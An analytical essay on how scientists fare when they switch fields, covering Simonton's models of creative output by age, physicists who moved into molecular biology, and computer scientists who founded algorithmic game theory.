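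The model's logic also supports treating a switch of field as a restart. At 45, a scientist with a potential of 300 ideas has published 67, has had another 98 that she has not yet published, and has 135 still to come. If nearly all of these are about topology, they are of little use to her in biology, and she needs a new stock of ideas. The new stock may not be as large as the old one. Simonton thinks creative potential depends partly on how richly a person's knowledge of a subject is connected, and a newcomer may never form as many connections as someone who has studied it since youth. If her potential in biology were half as large, the formula would halve her predicted output at every age.

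Late starters are an imperfect guide to switchers because most had not already spent 20 years on research in another field. A switcher may do better than a late starter because she already knows how to plan a study and write a paper, or worse because she has old commitments and habits. Studies of famous creators also leave out people who started late and never became known, so they can't show how often late starts succeed.

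Simonton's study of 911 operas by 59 composers offers some evidence that earlier experience carries over. It compared each opera's success with the composer's previous experience in the same kind of opera, other operas, other vocal music and all composition. The results suggested that composers could suffer from specialising too much and benefit from working in more than one form. But moving from comic to serious opera requires far less new learning than moving from topology to biology.

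The "10-year rule" is a common estimate that people need about a decade of intense study and practice to reach world-class standard in a subject. By this estimate, a scientist who started from nothing in a new field at 45 would reach that standard at about 55. Simonton notes that the most eminent composers needed less time than others, so an outstanding scientist might be quicker too. It is unknown whether she would also be quicker in her second field.

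The pivot penalty is steeper at higher career ages, which is some evidence against the idea that switching fields completely restarts a scientist's career clock. If it did, the years spent in the old field wouldn't matter. A partial restart seems most likely, with a few slow years followed by a long period of good output. The level of that output would depend on how much of the scientist's earlier experience is useful in the new field. Researchers could test this by following people who switched at 35, 45 and 55. The three groups should peak about the same number of years after switching if the clock restarts, and at about the same age if it keeps running.

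### Separating ageing from what comes with it

Aside from the effects of aging on the brain, older scientists often have more administrative duties, fewer working years left and a longer attachment to particular ideas than younger ones.

Simonton doubts that ageing brains alone cause the decline in creative output. He argues that ageing alone would not easily explain why the decline differs between subjects or why late starters peak later. The difference between subjects is the weaker evidence, because ageing could itself cause an earlier decline in mathematics than in history if mathematicians rely more on fluid ability and historians more on accumulated knowledge. In that case, ageing would handicap a historian who took up mathematics at 50 more than a mathematician who took up history.

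The evidence that older people cling to old ideas is weak. *Older adults can outperform younger adults in creative problem solving* (2026) describes an experiment in which people of different ages suggested solutions to a practical problem involving an egg. Older adults gave fewer obvious solutions than middle-aged adults (an average of 5.3 versus 6.4) and more of the less obvious ones. The participants were ordinary adults with no theory to defend, so the experiment is better evidence about flexible thinking than about attachment to old ideas.

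Jones and Weinberg followed the references of individual physicists and found that established researchers, who had more at stake, also turned to newer work in the early twentieth century as quantum mechanics developed. So older physicists did not simply ignore the new research while younger ones took over, though citing a new theory is easier than contributing to it. Scientists who switch fields are also unlikely to be attached to the new field's old theories, and are more likely to be attached to the methods they built their reputations on.

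Administrative duties can slow a senior scientist's move into a new field, and they are easier to change than age. *A Minimal Theory of Creative Ability* gives the example of successful scientists who move into management and have less time for creative work. Suppose a department head can spend only half her working week on a new field. Retraining that would take a full-time student three years would take her six, even if she learned as quickly. Someone who knew only that she took six years might conclude that she was too old to learn. An employer could avoid much of this delay by relieving her of other duties for the first few years.

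Older switchers can also look worse because they have fewer years left to work, even if ageing has no effect on them. The table below uses Simonton's formula, with the same rates as before, for scientists who began at 25 and will retire at 70. It assumes that each scientist's career clock restarts at the switch and that she has as much potential in the new field as in the old one. A "peak year" is one year's output at the formula's maximum rate.

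| Age at the move | Remaining output if she moves | Remaining output if she stays | Loss from moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 28.2 peak years | 31.8 peak years | 11% |
| 45 | 18.7 peak years | 22.6 peak years | 17% |
| 55 | 8.9 peak years | 12.7 peak years | 30% |

The loss nearly triples between ages 35 and 55, even though learning speed doesn't decline with age in this calculation. If the oldest scientist worked until 75 instead of 70, her loss would fall from 30 to 15 percent. Slower learning and a smaller stock of ideas in the new field would each add to these losses.

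## Physicists who moved into biology

Most of the physicists who helped found molecular biology moved into biology in their twenties or early thirties, so they had decades left to make up for the time they spent retraining. A few were already eminent when they switched, and their results were more mixed.

The table dates each move from the year the physicist began serious work on biology, which is partly a matter of judgement. Max Delbrück, for example, decided to learn biology in 1932 but didn't work on it full time until 1937.

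| Scientist | Age and standing at the move | What he had to learn | Partners | Years to first important result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Delbrück | 31; research assistant | Genetics, handling bacteria and viruses | Emory Ellis, Salvador Luria | 2 | How a virus multiplies in bacteria |
| Leo Szilard | 49; famous for the nuclear chain reaction | Bacterial genetics | Aaron Novick | 3 | A device for growing bacteria at a controlled rate |
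| Francis Crick | 31; unfinished doctorate | Biology, organic chemistry, crystallography | James Watson | 6 | The double helix |
| Maurice Wilkins | 29; doctorate and wartime research | Biology, X-ray study of large molecules | Raymond Gosling | 4 | Clear X-ray photographs of DNA |
| Seymour Benzer | 26; a year past his doctorate | Virus genetics | Delbrück, André Lwoff | 7 | A map of the inside of a gene |
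| Erwin Schrödinger | 55; Nobel laureate | Genetics | None | 1 | A book that drew physicists to biology |
| George Gamow | 49; known for nuclear physics and cosmology | Genetics, protein chemistry | Watson, Crick, Martynas Yčas | Under 1 | A genetic code that proved wrong |
| John Hopfield | Mid-thirties; professor of physics | Biochemistry | Robert Shulman | About 4 | How cells avoid copying errors |

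Of the eight physicists in the table, only Szilard, Schrödinger, Gamow and Hopfield were senior when they moved. Of these, only Szilard and Hopfield made biological research a large part of their later work. Schrödinger contributed mainly a book, and Gamow some theoretical papers. All eight physicists are famous, so the table cannot be used to estimate a success rate.

Szilard is the clearest case of an eminent physicist who learned a new field in middle age. In 1947 he took a summer course that Delbrück had founded, and then set up a laboratory with Novick, a chemist who was also new to biology. They built the chemostat, which drips fresh nutrients into a flask of bacteria while the same volume overflows. The bacteria can multiply only as fast as the drip allows, so an experimenter can hold their growth rate steady for weeks and watch mutants accumulate. Szilard and Novick described the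 device in 1950, but the French biologist Jacques Monod described a similar one that year, so biologists would have had it without Szilard.

### Delbrück and the 1935 gene paper

Delbrück began a doctorate on exploding stars but abandoned it, partly because the mathematics was too hard for him. He completed one on quantum mechanics in 1930. Hayes (1993) recounts in *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* that a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship then took him to Copenhagen to work with the physicist Niels Bohr. Physicists had recently accepted that light can behave as a wave or as a stream of particles but that no single experiment shows both. Bohr wondered whether biology contained a similar paradox, so that nobody could track all of an animal's molecules and also observe it as a living thing. Delbrück decided to learn some biology to find out.

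Delbrück was a promising young physicist with little reputation to lose when, in 1932, he became a theoretical consultant to the physicist Lise Meitner in Berlin, partly because a biology institute was close by. *Delbruck*, a profile in Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science*, describes his early career in physics as brilliant, and other physicists later confirmed an effect he had predicted. But he failed to realise that Meitner and her colleague Otto Hahn were splitting uranium atoms, an oversight he later called "immensely stupid".

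Delbrück organised a private discussion group, which the geneticist Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky and the radiation researcher Karl Zimmer joined. They had been measuring how radiation causes mutations in fruit flies. The three men met two or three times a week, often for ten hours, and in 1935 published a paper on mutation and the structure of the gene. Delbrück was mainly responsible for its theory:

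1. A gene stays the same for generations, even though the molecules around it constantly react.
2. It could do so if it were a molecule whose atoms sit in a stable arrangement. A mutation would be a jump to another stable arrangement.
3. The atoms need a certain energy, *W*, to make the jump, and random heat seldom supplies it. The average wait is τ × e^(*W*/*kT*), where *kT* is the typical energy of heat motion and τ is roughly the time of one atomic vibration.
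4. Radiation can deliver much more energy than *W* to a single spot, so it causes mutations that heat alone would rarely cause.

If τ is 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, an arrangement with a barrier of 30 *kT* lasts about a tenth of a second. Doubling the barrier to 60 *kT* makes it last about 36,000 years. Ordinary physics could therefore explain why genes are stable, although the theory did not indicate which molecule they were made of.

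The paper appeared in an obscure journal, and Delbrück joked that it got "a funeral first class". But one important reader, Luria, came across it in Rome, where he was a young doctor training in radiology and studying some physics, according to the genetics blog Genes to Genomes.

### Learning to work with phage

In 1937 the Rockefeller Foundation offered Delbrück a fellowship in biology that he had not asked for. He went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to study fruit flies with the leading geneticists of the day. He made a poor start, finding their jargon too difficult to master in a reasonable time.

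He then missed a seminar by Emory Ellis, a cancer researcher, and went to ask what it had been about. Ellis was studying *bacteriophages*, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. When he spread infected bacteria on a dish, each phage multiplied and killed the bacteria around it, leaving a clear spot large enough to count by eye. Delbrück thought this was like doing simple experiments on the atoms of biology, and asked to join him. Delbrück's theory had not led him to phage, the organism that made his name. *Deep Reads*, a guide to histories of the subject, points out that the 1935 paper doesn't mention it.

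Ellis already had the basic techniques and some growth curves. In their joint 1939 paper, he and Delbrück refined them into a repeatable experiment. They let phages attach to bacteria, then diluted the mixture so that newly released phages would rarely infect other bacteria. The number of clear spots stayed level for about half an hour, rose about a hundredfold as the bacteria burst, and levelled off again. Delbrück also worked out formulas for how quickly phages attach to bacteria, and used the statistics of rare events to estimate what fraction of phages produced a spot.

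Ellis went back to studying tumours after a year. By then Delbrück had learned enough to continue without him, but had no job in biology. In 1940 he took a junior post teaching physics at Vanderbilt University, and the Foundation paid half his salary on condition that he could spend half his time on biology. This resembled the support that Myers could not find among modern grants, which seldom pay scientists to change direction.

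### The 1943 experiment

Delbrück met Luria at the end of 1940, and they began working together the following summer. They wanted to know why, when phages wipe out a culture of bacteria, a few resistant bacteria usually survive and pass their resistance on. Either contact with the virus made these bacteria resistant, or they had already mutated by chance and the virus killed the rest. Testing a bacterium for resistance meant exposing it to the virus, so nobody could directly check whether it had been resistant beforehand.

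Luria saw that the two explanations predicted different patterns in separate cultures. Suppose each culture starts with one bacterium and doubles ten times, to 1,024 bacteria, before it is exposed to the virus.

- If the virus causes resistance, each of the 1,024 bacteria has the same small chance of surviving. Every culture gets the same exposure, so the counts should differ only as much as random samples do. For rare events, that makes the *variance* (the average squared distance from the mean) about equal to the mean.
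- If mutation comes first, the count depends on when it happened. A mutation after three doublings has seven more doublings to spread and leaves 128 resistant bacteria. One after the last doubling leaves a single resistant bacterium.

Early mutations are rare because few bacteria exist yet, but each leaves many descendants. These two effects cancel out, so each generation contributes the same number of resistant bacteria on average. Most cultures should have few or no resistant bacteria, and an occasional culture should have a great many. Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, compared this to a slot machine, where most players lose and a few hit the jackpot.

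In one experiment they grew 87 small cultures and tested every bacterium in each. The mean was 28.6 resistant bacteria per culture. The last column shows the counts expected from that mean if the virus had caused the resistance.

| Resistant bacteria in the culture | Cultures observed | Cultures expected if the virus caused resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 0 |
| 1–10 | 34 | 0 |
| 11–20 | 6 | 5 |
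| 21–50 | 7 | 82 |
| Over 50 | 11 | 0 |

The variance between cultures was 6,431, more than 200 times the mean. Luria and Delbrück had also checked that their counting method did not cause this variation. Ten samples from a single culture had a mean of 16.7 and a variance of 15, as expected from random sampling.

Luria and Delbrück also estimated how often the mutation occurred. If a culture has *m* mutations on average, the chance that it has none is e^(−*m*). A third of the 87 cultures had no resistant bacteria, so *m* was about 1.1. Each culture held about 240 million bacteria, which gives a rate of about one mutation for every 300 million divisions. A second method, based on the mean number of resistant bacteria, gave a rate several times higher, and the counts generally varied even more than the theory predicted. They suspected that mutations were more common early in a culture's growth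 than they had assumed. The conclusion that resistance came before exposure doesn't depend on the exact rate.

Many biologists had believed that bacteria adapt directly to their surroundings, so Luria and Delbrück's experiment helped to bring bacteria into genetics. A footnote in their paper reads: "Theory by M. D., experiments by S. E. L." Luria thought of the comparison and wrote to Delbrück about it, and Delbrück supplied the mathematics two weeks later. Delbrück had by then worked full-time in biology for six years, but his contribution was mathematics that a physicist could do well, applied to a biologist's question.

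### Ideas that failed

Gamow moved much faster. He was a friend of Delbrück's from Copenhagen. According to *The Roots of Bioinformatics*, he wrote to Watson and Crick, who didn't know him, soon after their 1953 paper on DNA. He wanted to know how DNA, which has four kinds of base, could specify proteins, which cells build from 20 kinds of amino acid. Two bases in a row give only 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, which is too few, while three give 64.

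Gamow proposed that amino acids fit into diamond-shaped gaps along the double helix, with a base at each corner. Two opposite corners hold one of DNA's two matched base pairs, and the other two can hold any bases. If turning a diamond round makes no difference, there are 2 choices for the matched pair and 10 for the other two bases, which gives 20 kinds of gap.

The match with the 20 amino acids was a coincidence. Neighbouring diamonds share bases, so each amino acid would limit which ones could come next. In any code of overlapping triplets, two neighbouring amino acids together depend on only four bases, which have 4⁴ = 256 arrangements, while 20 amino acids can form 400 ordered pairs. In 1957 the biologist Sydney Brenner showed that amino acids in known proteins had too many different neighbours for any such code to work. Gamow was also wrong to think that cells assemble proteins directly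 on DNA.

Gamow's proposed genetic code was wrong, but it gave biologists a precise problem to work on. His feel for elegant solutions, which had served him well in physics, had not helped him guess how cells work. Two biochemists, Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei, identified the first word of the real code in 1961. They added an artificial molecule made of one repeated base to the contents of broken bacteria, and it produced a protein made of one repeated amino acid.

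Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* (1944) presented Delbrück's theory of the gene to a wide audience and suggested that biology might reveal new laws of physics. Max Perutz, a chemist by training who led the Cambridge group that Crick joined, argued in 1987 that the true parts of the book were not original and that most of the original parts were already known to be wrong when Schrödinger wrote them. He thought chemistry, which Schrödinger had largely ignored, resolved the supposed conflict between life and the laws of physics.

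Perutz was probably right about the book's science, but the book also helped recruit physicists to biology. *Biophysics*, an essay on the subject's history, notes that it reached physicists who were tired of war work and looking for something new. The historian Daniel Kevles thinks it probably led more people to work on biological problems than to search for new laws. No paradox turned up, and molecular biologists explained heredity with ordinary chemistry.

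Some senior physicists who moved into biology found little demand there for what they most wanted to contribute. Mario Ageno became head of the physics laboratory at Italy's national health institute in 1959 and turned from nuclear physics to the physical foundations of biology. *Mario Ageno and the status of biophysics* describes his disappointment with molecular biology, which he thought had reduced physics to a set of techniques.

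Delbrück had less success with his second biological subject. In the early 1950s, in his mid-forties, he switched from studying phage to studying the senses. As with phage, he looked for a simple organism, choosing *Phycomyces*, a fungus whose stalks bend towards light, and built up a group to study it. The group held eight workshops over twelve years, and he worked on the fungus until his death in 1981. Hayes reports no major breakthrough in nearly 30 years, although the group produced an influential model of how the fungus adapts to light and good evidence about which pigment detects it.

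Delbrück's two moves allow a rare comparison within one career. His ability and approach to research were much the same both times, but phages multiply in half an hour, while *Phycomyces* takes months to produce the offspring that geneticists need. A colleague thought the group should have worked out the fungus's genetics and biochemistry first, instead of producing models with little experimental support. The comparison favours the view that results depend on how well the method suits the problem. However, Delbrück was also older by the second move, and researchers who studied the senses in other organisms made no breakthrough either.

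### Two late moves into brain research

According to Smith's *Origins of molecular neurobiology*, several of the physicists who had entered biology decided about two decades later that its main molecular problems were solved, and turned to the nervous system. Crick did so in 1976, at about 60, when he moved to the Salk Institute in California.

Hopfield also moved on to the brain, after about ten years of work on biological molecules. In 1982, when he was 48, he published a model of memory that closely resembles a physicist's model of a magnet. Each model nerve cell is either on (+1) or off (−1), and each pair of cells has a connection whose strength depends on the memories stored in the network. Hopfield defined an energy for the whole network:

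*E* = −(sum over all pairs of *w*ᵢⱼ × *s*ᵢ × *s*ⱼ)

Here *s*ᵢ is the state of cell *i*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between cells *i* and *j*. The network stores one memory when each *w*ᵢⱼ equals the product of the two cells' states in that memory. Cells then switch one at a time whenever switching would lower the energy.

Suppose a network of four cells stores the pattern +1, +1, −1, −1. All six pairs agree with their connections, so the energy is −6. If the first cell starts wrong, at −1, the three pairs that include it disagree and the other three agree, so the energy is 0. Switching any other cell would raise the energy, but switching the first cell back lowers it to −6 and recovers the whole memory.

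Hopfield shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 largely for this work. It is a good example of far transfer, because he applied nearly the same mathematics to a completely different subject. He already had years of experience in biology when he did it. According to *Emergence in molecular biology*, a 2009 blog post, he warned that "function" is not a word in physics, and that physicists who don't learn about it will be "in a sandbox playing by themselves". The Japanese engineer Shun'ichi Amari had already described a similar network in 1972, and the physicist William Little another in 1974, but Hopfield's version attracted far more physicists to the subject.

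Crick brought no comparable method to the study of the brain. He read widely, questioned specialists and proposed theories, developing the best known with the younger neuroscientist Christof Koch. In 1990 they suggested that groups of nerve cells firing together about 40 times a second might underlie conscious awareness, but they later gave up the idea that such rhythms were enough. Crick's main achievement in the field was to persuade more scientists that consciousness was a respectable subject for experiments. This was a benefit of his eminence, since a less famous person could hardly have done it, but it was a smaller achievement than the double helix. Crick was 12 years older when he turned to the brain than Hopfield was when he published his network, but he also chose a problem that remains unsolved, so age alone can't explain the difference in their results.

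### The dispute over how much physics contributed

Scientists wrote many of the early histories of molecular biology and tended to give physicists a leading role. *Molecular Biology*, an essay on the field's origins, lists Delbrück, Watson, Crick, Wilkins and Benzer among those who acknowledged a debt to Schrödinger's book. It also quotes the suspicion that scientists in the new field were claiming prestigious founders for it. Delbrück's inclusion is a reason for caution, since he had turned to biology 12 years before the book came out.

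Historians have since offered other accounts. Keller (1990), in *Physics and the emergence of molecular biology*, argued that biologists gained largely social authority from physics, along with a language and a confident attitude to the problem of life. Rasmussen (1997), in *The Midcentury Biophysics Bubble*, linked the postwar growth of American biophysics to the prestige physics had won from the atomic bomb, and thought much of that growth was a passing boom. *The molecular vista*, a survey of recent scholarship, calls the case for the physicists' critical role "always partisan" and gives more weight to chemistry. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, notes that a biophysical tradition existed before molecular biology emerged in the 1930s.

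Other historians have focused on the Rockefeller Foundation. Warren Weaver, a mathematician who ran its natural science programme, wanted to bring the methods of physics and chemistry into biology, and used the name "molecular biology" in 1938. In *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), Lily Kay estimated that the Foundation spent about $25 million on the subject in the United States between 1932 and 1959, and argued that its priorities shaped the whole field. Pnina Abir-Am was more sceptical in a 1982 article, where she said she thought the Foundation's policy had favoured the transfer of physical techniques and given physical scientists power over biology, while neglecting biologists with new ideas.

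Delbrück's career supports parts of both accounts. The Foundation paid for his visit to Bohr, his move to Caltech and half his salary at Vanderbilt, and without it he would probably have had to remain a physicist. But it supported him partly because it was looking for physicists. A young biologist with an equally good idea might have had more trouble getting money, and historians can't tell what such people would have discovered with funding.

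The case for the biochemists rests mainly on DNA. Oswald Avery, a medical researcher at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, spent years purifying the substance that could turn harmless pneumonia bacteria into dangerous ones and make the change hereditary. In 1944 he and two colleagues published strong evidence that it was DNA. Delbrück had read about the work a year earlier in a letter Avery wrote to his brother, who, like Delbrück, worked at Vanderbilt.

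Delbrück's research hardly suggests that he recognised the letter's significance, as Vanderbilt University's *Pathfinders in Biology* claims he did. The phage researchers did not take up DNA as the genetic material until Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase's experiment pointed to it in 1952. Hershey and Chase labelled the DNA and protein of phages with different radioactive elements, and found that the DNA entered the bacteria while most of the protein stayed outside. Hayes considers this evidence less rigorous than Avery's. He offers some excuses for the delay, such as the common belief that DNA was too monotonous to carry complex information. But Luria admitted that he and Delbrück had not been thinking biochemically, and had even reacted against biochemistry.

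Some of this separation continued after 1952. A bacteriologist's memoir, *Chromosome replication, cell growth, division and shape*, reports that Delbrück's followers hardly exchanged information with the chemists around Arthur Kornberg, who worked out how cells copy DNA. Physicists could study how genes behave without chemistry, but they needed it to find out what genes are made of.

Watson and Crick also depended on chemists. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff had found that two of DNA's bases occur in equal amounts, as do the other two. Rosalind Franklin, a physical chemist, and Gosling supplied the best X-ray data. Jerry Donohue, a chemist who shared their office, told them that textbooks showed some of the bases in the wrong form. Without knowing this, they could not have paired the bases correctly.

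### Methods, simple organisms or standing

Specific methods are the easiest contribution to trace. Delbrück brought statistics to the 1943 experiment, and in 1952 Crick helped to work out the pattern a helical molecule produces when X-rays pass through it, which he later used to interpret the data on DNA. According to Carnegie Science, a group of nuclear physicists in Washington began applying the tools of their field to living cells in 1946. Yet the biologist Harold Varmus says that the physicists who helped to create molecular genetics contributed analytical skill but "were not really doing physics". This is true of the 1943 experiment, which required no physics and could have been devised by any biologist with enough mathematics.

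Biologists had the idea of studying a simple organism first, though physicists often get credit for it. The geneticist H. J. Muller had suggested phage as a model for the gene in 1922, and Ellis was already working on it when Delbrück arrived. Delbrück's contribution was to get others to stick to this choice. In 1944 he persuaded phage researchers to concentrate on the same seven phages and one strain of bacteria, so that laboratories could compare their results. In 1945 he founded an annual summer course for newcomers, who at first had to pass a mathematics test, and he was its main instructor for the first three years. At least 30 of the roughly 130 students on the first ten courses became recognised researchers in phage or bacterial genetics. This work was as much leadership as physics, and since Delbrück was hardly known in his home field, it can't have depended on fame there.

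The physicists' reputations helped most in attracting money and recruits, and less in solving problems. Schrödinger's drew readers to an idea that had gone almost unnoticed when Delbrück published it, and Crick's later helped make consciousness a subject of laboratory research. The recruits were not mainly physicists, though. Hayes reports that until 1953 about as many people entered phage research from biology as from the physical sciences.

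Physicists seem to have contributed to phage research mainly through better experiments and clearer reasoning, and most of those who did so were young enough to learn biology from the beginning. Szilard and Hopfield are more relevant examples for an eminent physicist than Delbrück or Crick. Szilard took a beginners' course at 49 and went to work in a laboratory, and Hopfield studied biological molecules for about a decade before he proposed his model of memory.

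## Computer scientists and physicists who moved into economics

In the late 1990s a group of theoretical computer scientists, several of them already eminent, took up *game theory*, which economists had used for decades to study mathematically how people choose when each person's best choice depends on what others do. The computer scientists wanted to know how well the internet could work when its users and service providers each act in their own interest. At about the same time, some physicists began studying financial markets and called their subject *econophysics*. Game theorists gave the computer scientists prizes and seats on the council of their main society, but twenty years later the physicists still had little influence on economists.

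### The founders of algorithmic game theory

Four papers did much to establish the new subject, which computer scientists call *algorithmic game theory*. The table gives the authors' ages when each paper first appeared at a conference.

| Subject | Senior author | Junior author | First appeared | First major prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cost of selfish behaviour | Christos Papadimitriou, 49 | Elias Koutsoupias, his former student | 1999 | Gödel Prize, 2012 |
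| Rules for selfish participants | Noam Nisan, 37 | Amir Ronen, 33 or 34, a doctoral student | 1999 | Gödel Prize, 2012 |
| Selfish drivers in a network | Éva Tardos, 43 | Tim Roughgarden, 25, her doctoral student | 2000 | Gödel Prize, 2012 |
| The difficulty of finding an equilibrium | Papadimitriou, 56 | Constantinos Daskalakis, 25, his doctoral student | 2006 | Kalai Prize, 2008 |

The computer scientist Paul Goldberg also co-wrote the fourth paper. Papadimitriou, Nisan and Tardos were professors with strong reputations in computer science, and Papadimitriou had written a standard textbook on *computational complexity*, the study of how much computing a problem requires. No economist co-wrote any of the four papers.

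Moving into economics was a smaller change for these researchers than it sounds. *congratulations noam* (2016), a blog post by fellow complexity theorists, reports that a colleague described Nisan's turn to economics in the mid-1990s as "walking away" from complexity, but it also credits him with connecting the social side of the problem to structures that computer scientists already used to study communication between machines. Papadimitriou had worked on games between players with limited computing power in the early 1990s, so he was not a complete newcomer in 1999.

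### The cost of selfish driving

The economist Arthur Pigou described a simple case of wasteful selfishness in 1920. In its modern form, it works like this:

1. Many drivers travel between two towns, and each can take a wide road or a narrow one. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of drivers who use it.
2. The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so selfish drivers all choose it. Then *x* = 1, and the average journey takes 1 hour.
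3. If a planner sends a share *x* down the narrow road and the rest down the wide one, the average journey takes *x* × *x* + (1 − *x*) × 1 hours. This is lowest when *x* = 1/2, at 3/4 of an hour.
4. Selfish driving therefore takes 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3 times as long as the best plan.

The drivers' choices in step 2 form a *Nash equilibrium*, which means nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. The planner's split is not an equilibrium, because anyone on the wide road could save time by switching.

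Economists usually ask how to remove this kind of waste. A toll on the narrow road worth half an hour of each driver's time would remove it here, because the two roads would then be equally attractive when half the drivers used each. In *Worst-case equilibria* (1999), Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou asked instead how bad the outcome could be without intervention. They proposed dividing the cost of the worst equilibrium by the cost of the best possible outcome. Papadimitriou named this ratio the *price of anarchy* in 2001, according to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019).

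This approach came from computer science. When a computer can't find the best answer to a problem in a reasonable time, researchers look for a fast method and prove how far its answer can fall short in the worst case. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou had already used a worst-case ratio to judge methods that must act without knowing the future. They then applied the idea to a system whose users don't coordinate.

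They studied only a very simple network. In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved that the ratio can't exceed 4/3 in any network where the delay on each road rises in a straight line with traffic. Later researchers found a short proof. Let *f* be the traffic on a road at equilibrium, *g* the traffic there under the best plan, and *ax* + *b* the delay when traffic is *x*.

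1. At equilibrium, everyone is on the quickest route available. If the delays were fixed at their equilibrium levels, no other plan could reduce the total time. So the sum of (*af* + *b*) × *f* over all roads is no more than the sum of (*af* + *b*) × *g*.
2. On each road, (*af* + *b*) × *g* differs from the true cost under the best plan, (*ag* + *b*) × *g*, by *a* × (*f* − *g*) × *g*.
3. Two numbers that add up to *f* have the largest product when both are *f*/2, so (*f* − *g*) × *g* is at most *f*²/4. The difference in step 2 is therefore at most a quarter of the road's equilibrium cost.
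4. Adding up the roads, the equilibrium total is at most the best total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total. Three-quarters of the equilibrium total is thus no more than the best total, which gives the limit of 4/3.

The proof doesn't depend on how the roads connect. Pigou's two roads are already as bad as any network of this kind can be. The example, the idea of equilibrium and the knowledge that selfish choices can be wasteful came from economics, and computer scientists asked the question that led to a guaranteed limit on that waste for every network of this kind.

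The guarantee fails when delays rise more steeply. If the narrow road takes *x*¹⁰ hours, selfish drivers still spend an hour each, but the best plan takes an average of 0.28 hours, so the ratio is about 3.5. Steeper delays can increase the ratio without limit. Roughgarden and Tardos found another guarantee for such cases. As long as delays never fall when traffic increases, selfish drivers spend no more total time than the best plan would need for twice as much traffic.

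A worst case can also be a poor guide to ordinary traffic. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) cites an estimate of between 1.11 and 1.22 for an upper bound on the price of anarchy in Singapore, so the real figure is probably lower. Even in Pigou's example, the price of anarchy falls to 1.07 if four times as many drivers use the same roads, because most of them have to take the wide road under any plan.

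The ratio also depends on what the total includes. If every driver had to spend another hour on a road with no alternative, nobody would behave differently, but the ratio would fall from 4/3 to 2/1.75, or 1.14. This matters little for travel time, which has a natural zero, but more in economics, where researchers often measure people's welfare on a scale whose zero is arbitrary. *Computer Science and Game Theory*, a survey, defines the ratio on the condition that welfare is always positive.

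### Rules for selfish participants

Nisan and Ronen worked on *mechanism design*, a field economists had developed to find rules that produce a good overall result when people pursue their own interests. In one problem, several people own machines, and a manager wants to finish a set of jobs as soon as possible. Only the owners know how long each job would take on their machines, and they may lie.

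The manager could auction each job separately, giving it to the owner who asks for the least and paying the second-lowest amount asked. Economists already knew that nobody gains by lying in such an auction. But suppose there are three identical jobs, and one machine needs 0.9 hours per job while two others need 1 hour. The fastest machine wins all three auctions and finishes after 2.7 hours, while giving each machine one job would take only 1 hour.

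With *n* machines, this method can take up to *n* times as long as the best schedule. Nisan and Ronen proved that no deterministic rule that makes honesty the best policy can guarantee a schedule less than twice as long as the best. They suspected that no such rule could guarantee better than *n* times, and Koutsoupias and two colleagues published a proof in 2023. The question had stayed open for more than twenty years, which suggests that the newcomers had found a hard problem and not merely restated an old one.

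In their paper, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou studied the Nash equilibrium, a central concept in economics. John Nash had proved around 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and choices has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random, but his proof gives no quick way to find one. Daskalakis and his colleagues showed that a fast method for finding equilibria would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

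Solving a problem in this family is like following a path through an enormous maze. We know where the path begins and can see the next step from any point, but reaching the end may take more steps than any computer could complete. Papadimitriou had defined the family in 1994. Two other computer scientists, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng, soon showed that finding a Nash equilibrium is this hard even in two-player games.

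If computers can't find an equilibrium in a reasonable time, economists have less reason to assume that people or markets reach one. This is a serious challenge to using equilibrium as a general prediction, but it applies to the hardest games. Computers can easily find equilibria in road networks like Pigou's, and many other games that economists study have a structure that makes this easy too. The result is most useful as a reason to check whether people could find a particular equilibrium.

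### How economists received the work

The Gödel Prize is poor evidence of what economists thought. The European Association for Theoretical Computer Science (EATCS) awards it jointly with another computer science organisation, and the six judges in 2012 were all computer scientists, so the newcomers' own colleagues judged their work. EATCS's *The Gödel Prize 2012* (2012) praises the first three papers for laying the foundation of a field that "has greatly enriched both fields".

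The Kalai Prize is better evidence, because it comes from the Game Theory Society, which includes many economists. But a computer scientist, Yoav Shoham, paid to establish it, and it is for work that connects game theory and computer science. According to *Prize in Game Theory and Computer Science of the Game Theory Society* (2013), the economist Roger Myerson appointed that year's judging committee, which included Goldberg and Tardos, two of the field's founders.

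Game theorists clearly accepted some of the founders as colleagues. Papadimitriou was on the Game Theory Society's council when the society announced the Gödel Prize (Game Theory Society, 2012). Nisan was on the council four years later, as Vohra (2016) mentions in *Knuth Prize Awarded to Pioneer of Algorithmic Game Theory*. *Games and Economic Behavior*, a leading game theory journal, published Nisan and Ronen's paper in 2001 and one by Roughgarden and Tardos in 2004. Citations by economists outside game theory would better measure the work's influence on economics as a whole, but how often they cite it is much less clear.

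The founders' main jobs stayed in computer science or mathematics, though Nisan also belongs to a Hebrew University centre where economists, mathematicians and others study rational behaviour. In 2019 Roughgarden won a prize from INFORMS, an organisation for operations research (the use of mathematics to plan and manage complex systems). INFORMS's *Tim Roughgarden* calls algorithmic game theory important to operations research and computer science, in a sentence that doesn't mention economics.

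Economists did some of the most important work on online advertising, although people sometimes point to it as the field's great practical success. Search companies auction the positions beside their results, and each winner pays the next-highest bid for every click. Suppose the first position brings 100 clicks and the second brings 80, and that three advertisers value a click at $10, $8 and $2. If they all bid what a click is worth to them, the first advertiser pays $8 a click and gains $200. If she bid $7 instead, she would take the second position, pay $2 a click and gain $640. In 2007 Benjamin Edelman, Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz, and separately Hal Varian, published analyses of how advertisers behave in these auctions. The four won the Kalai Prize for this work, which they did after the companies had begun using the auctions.

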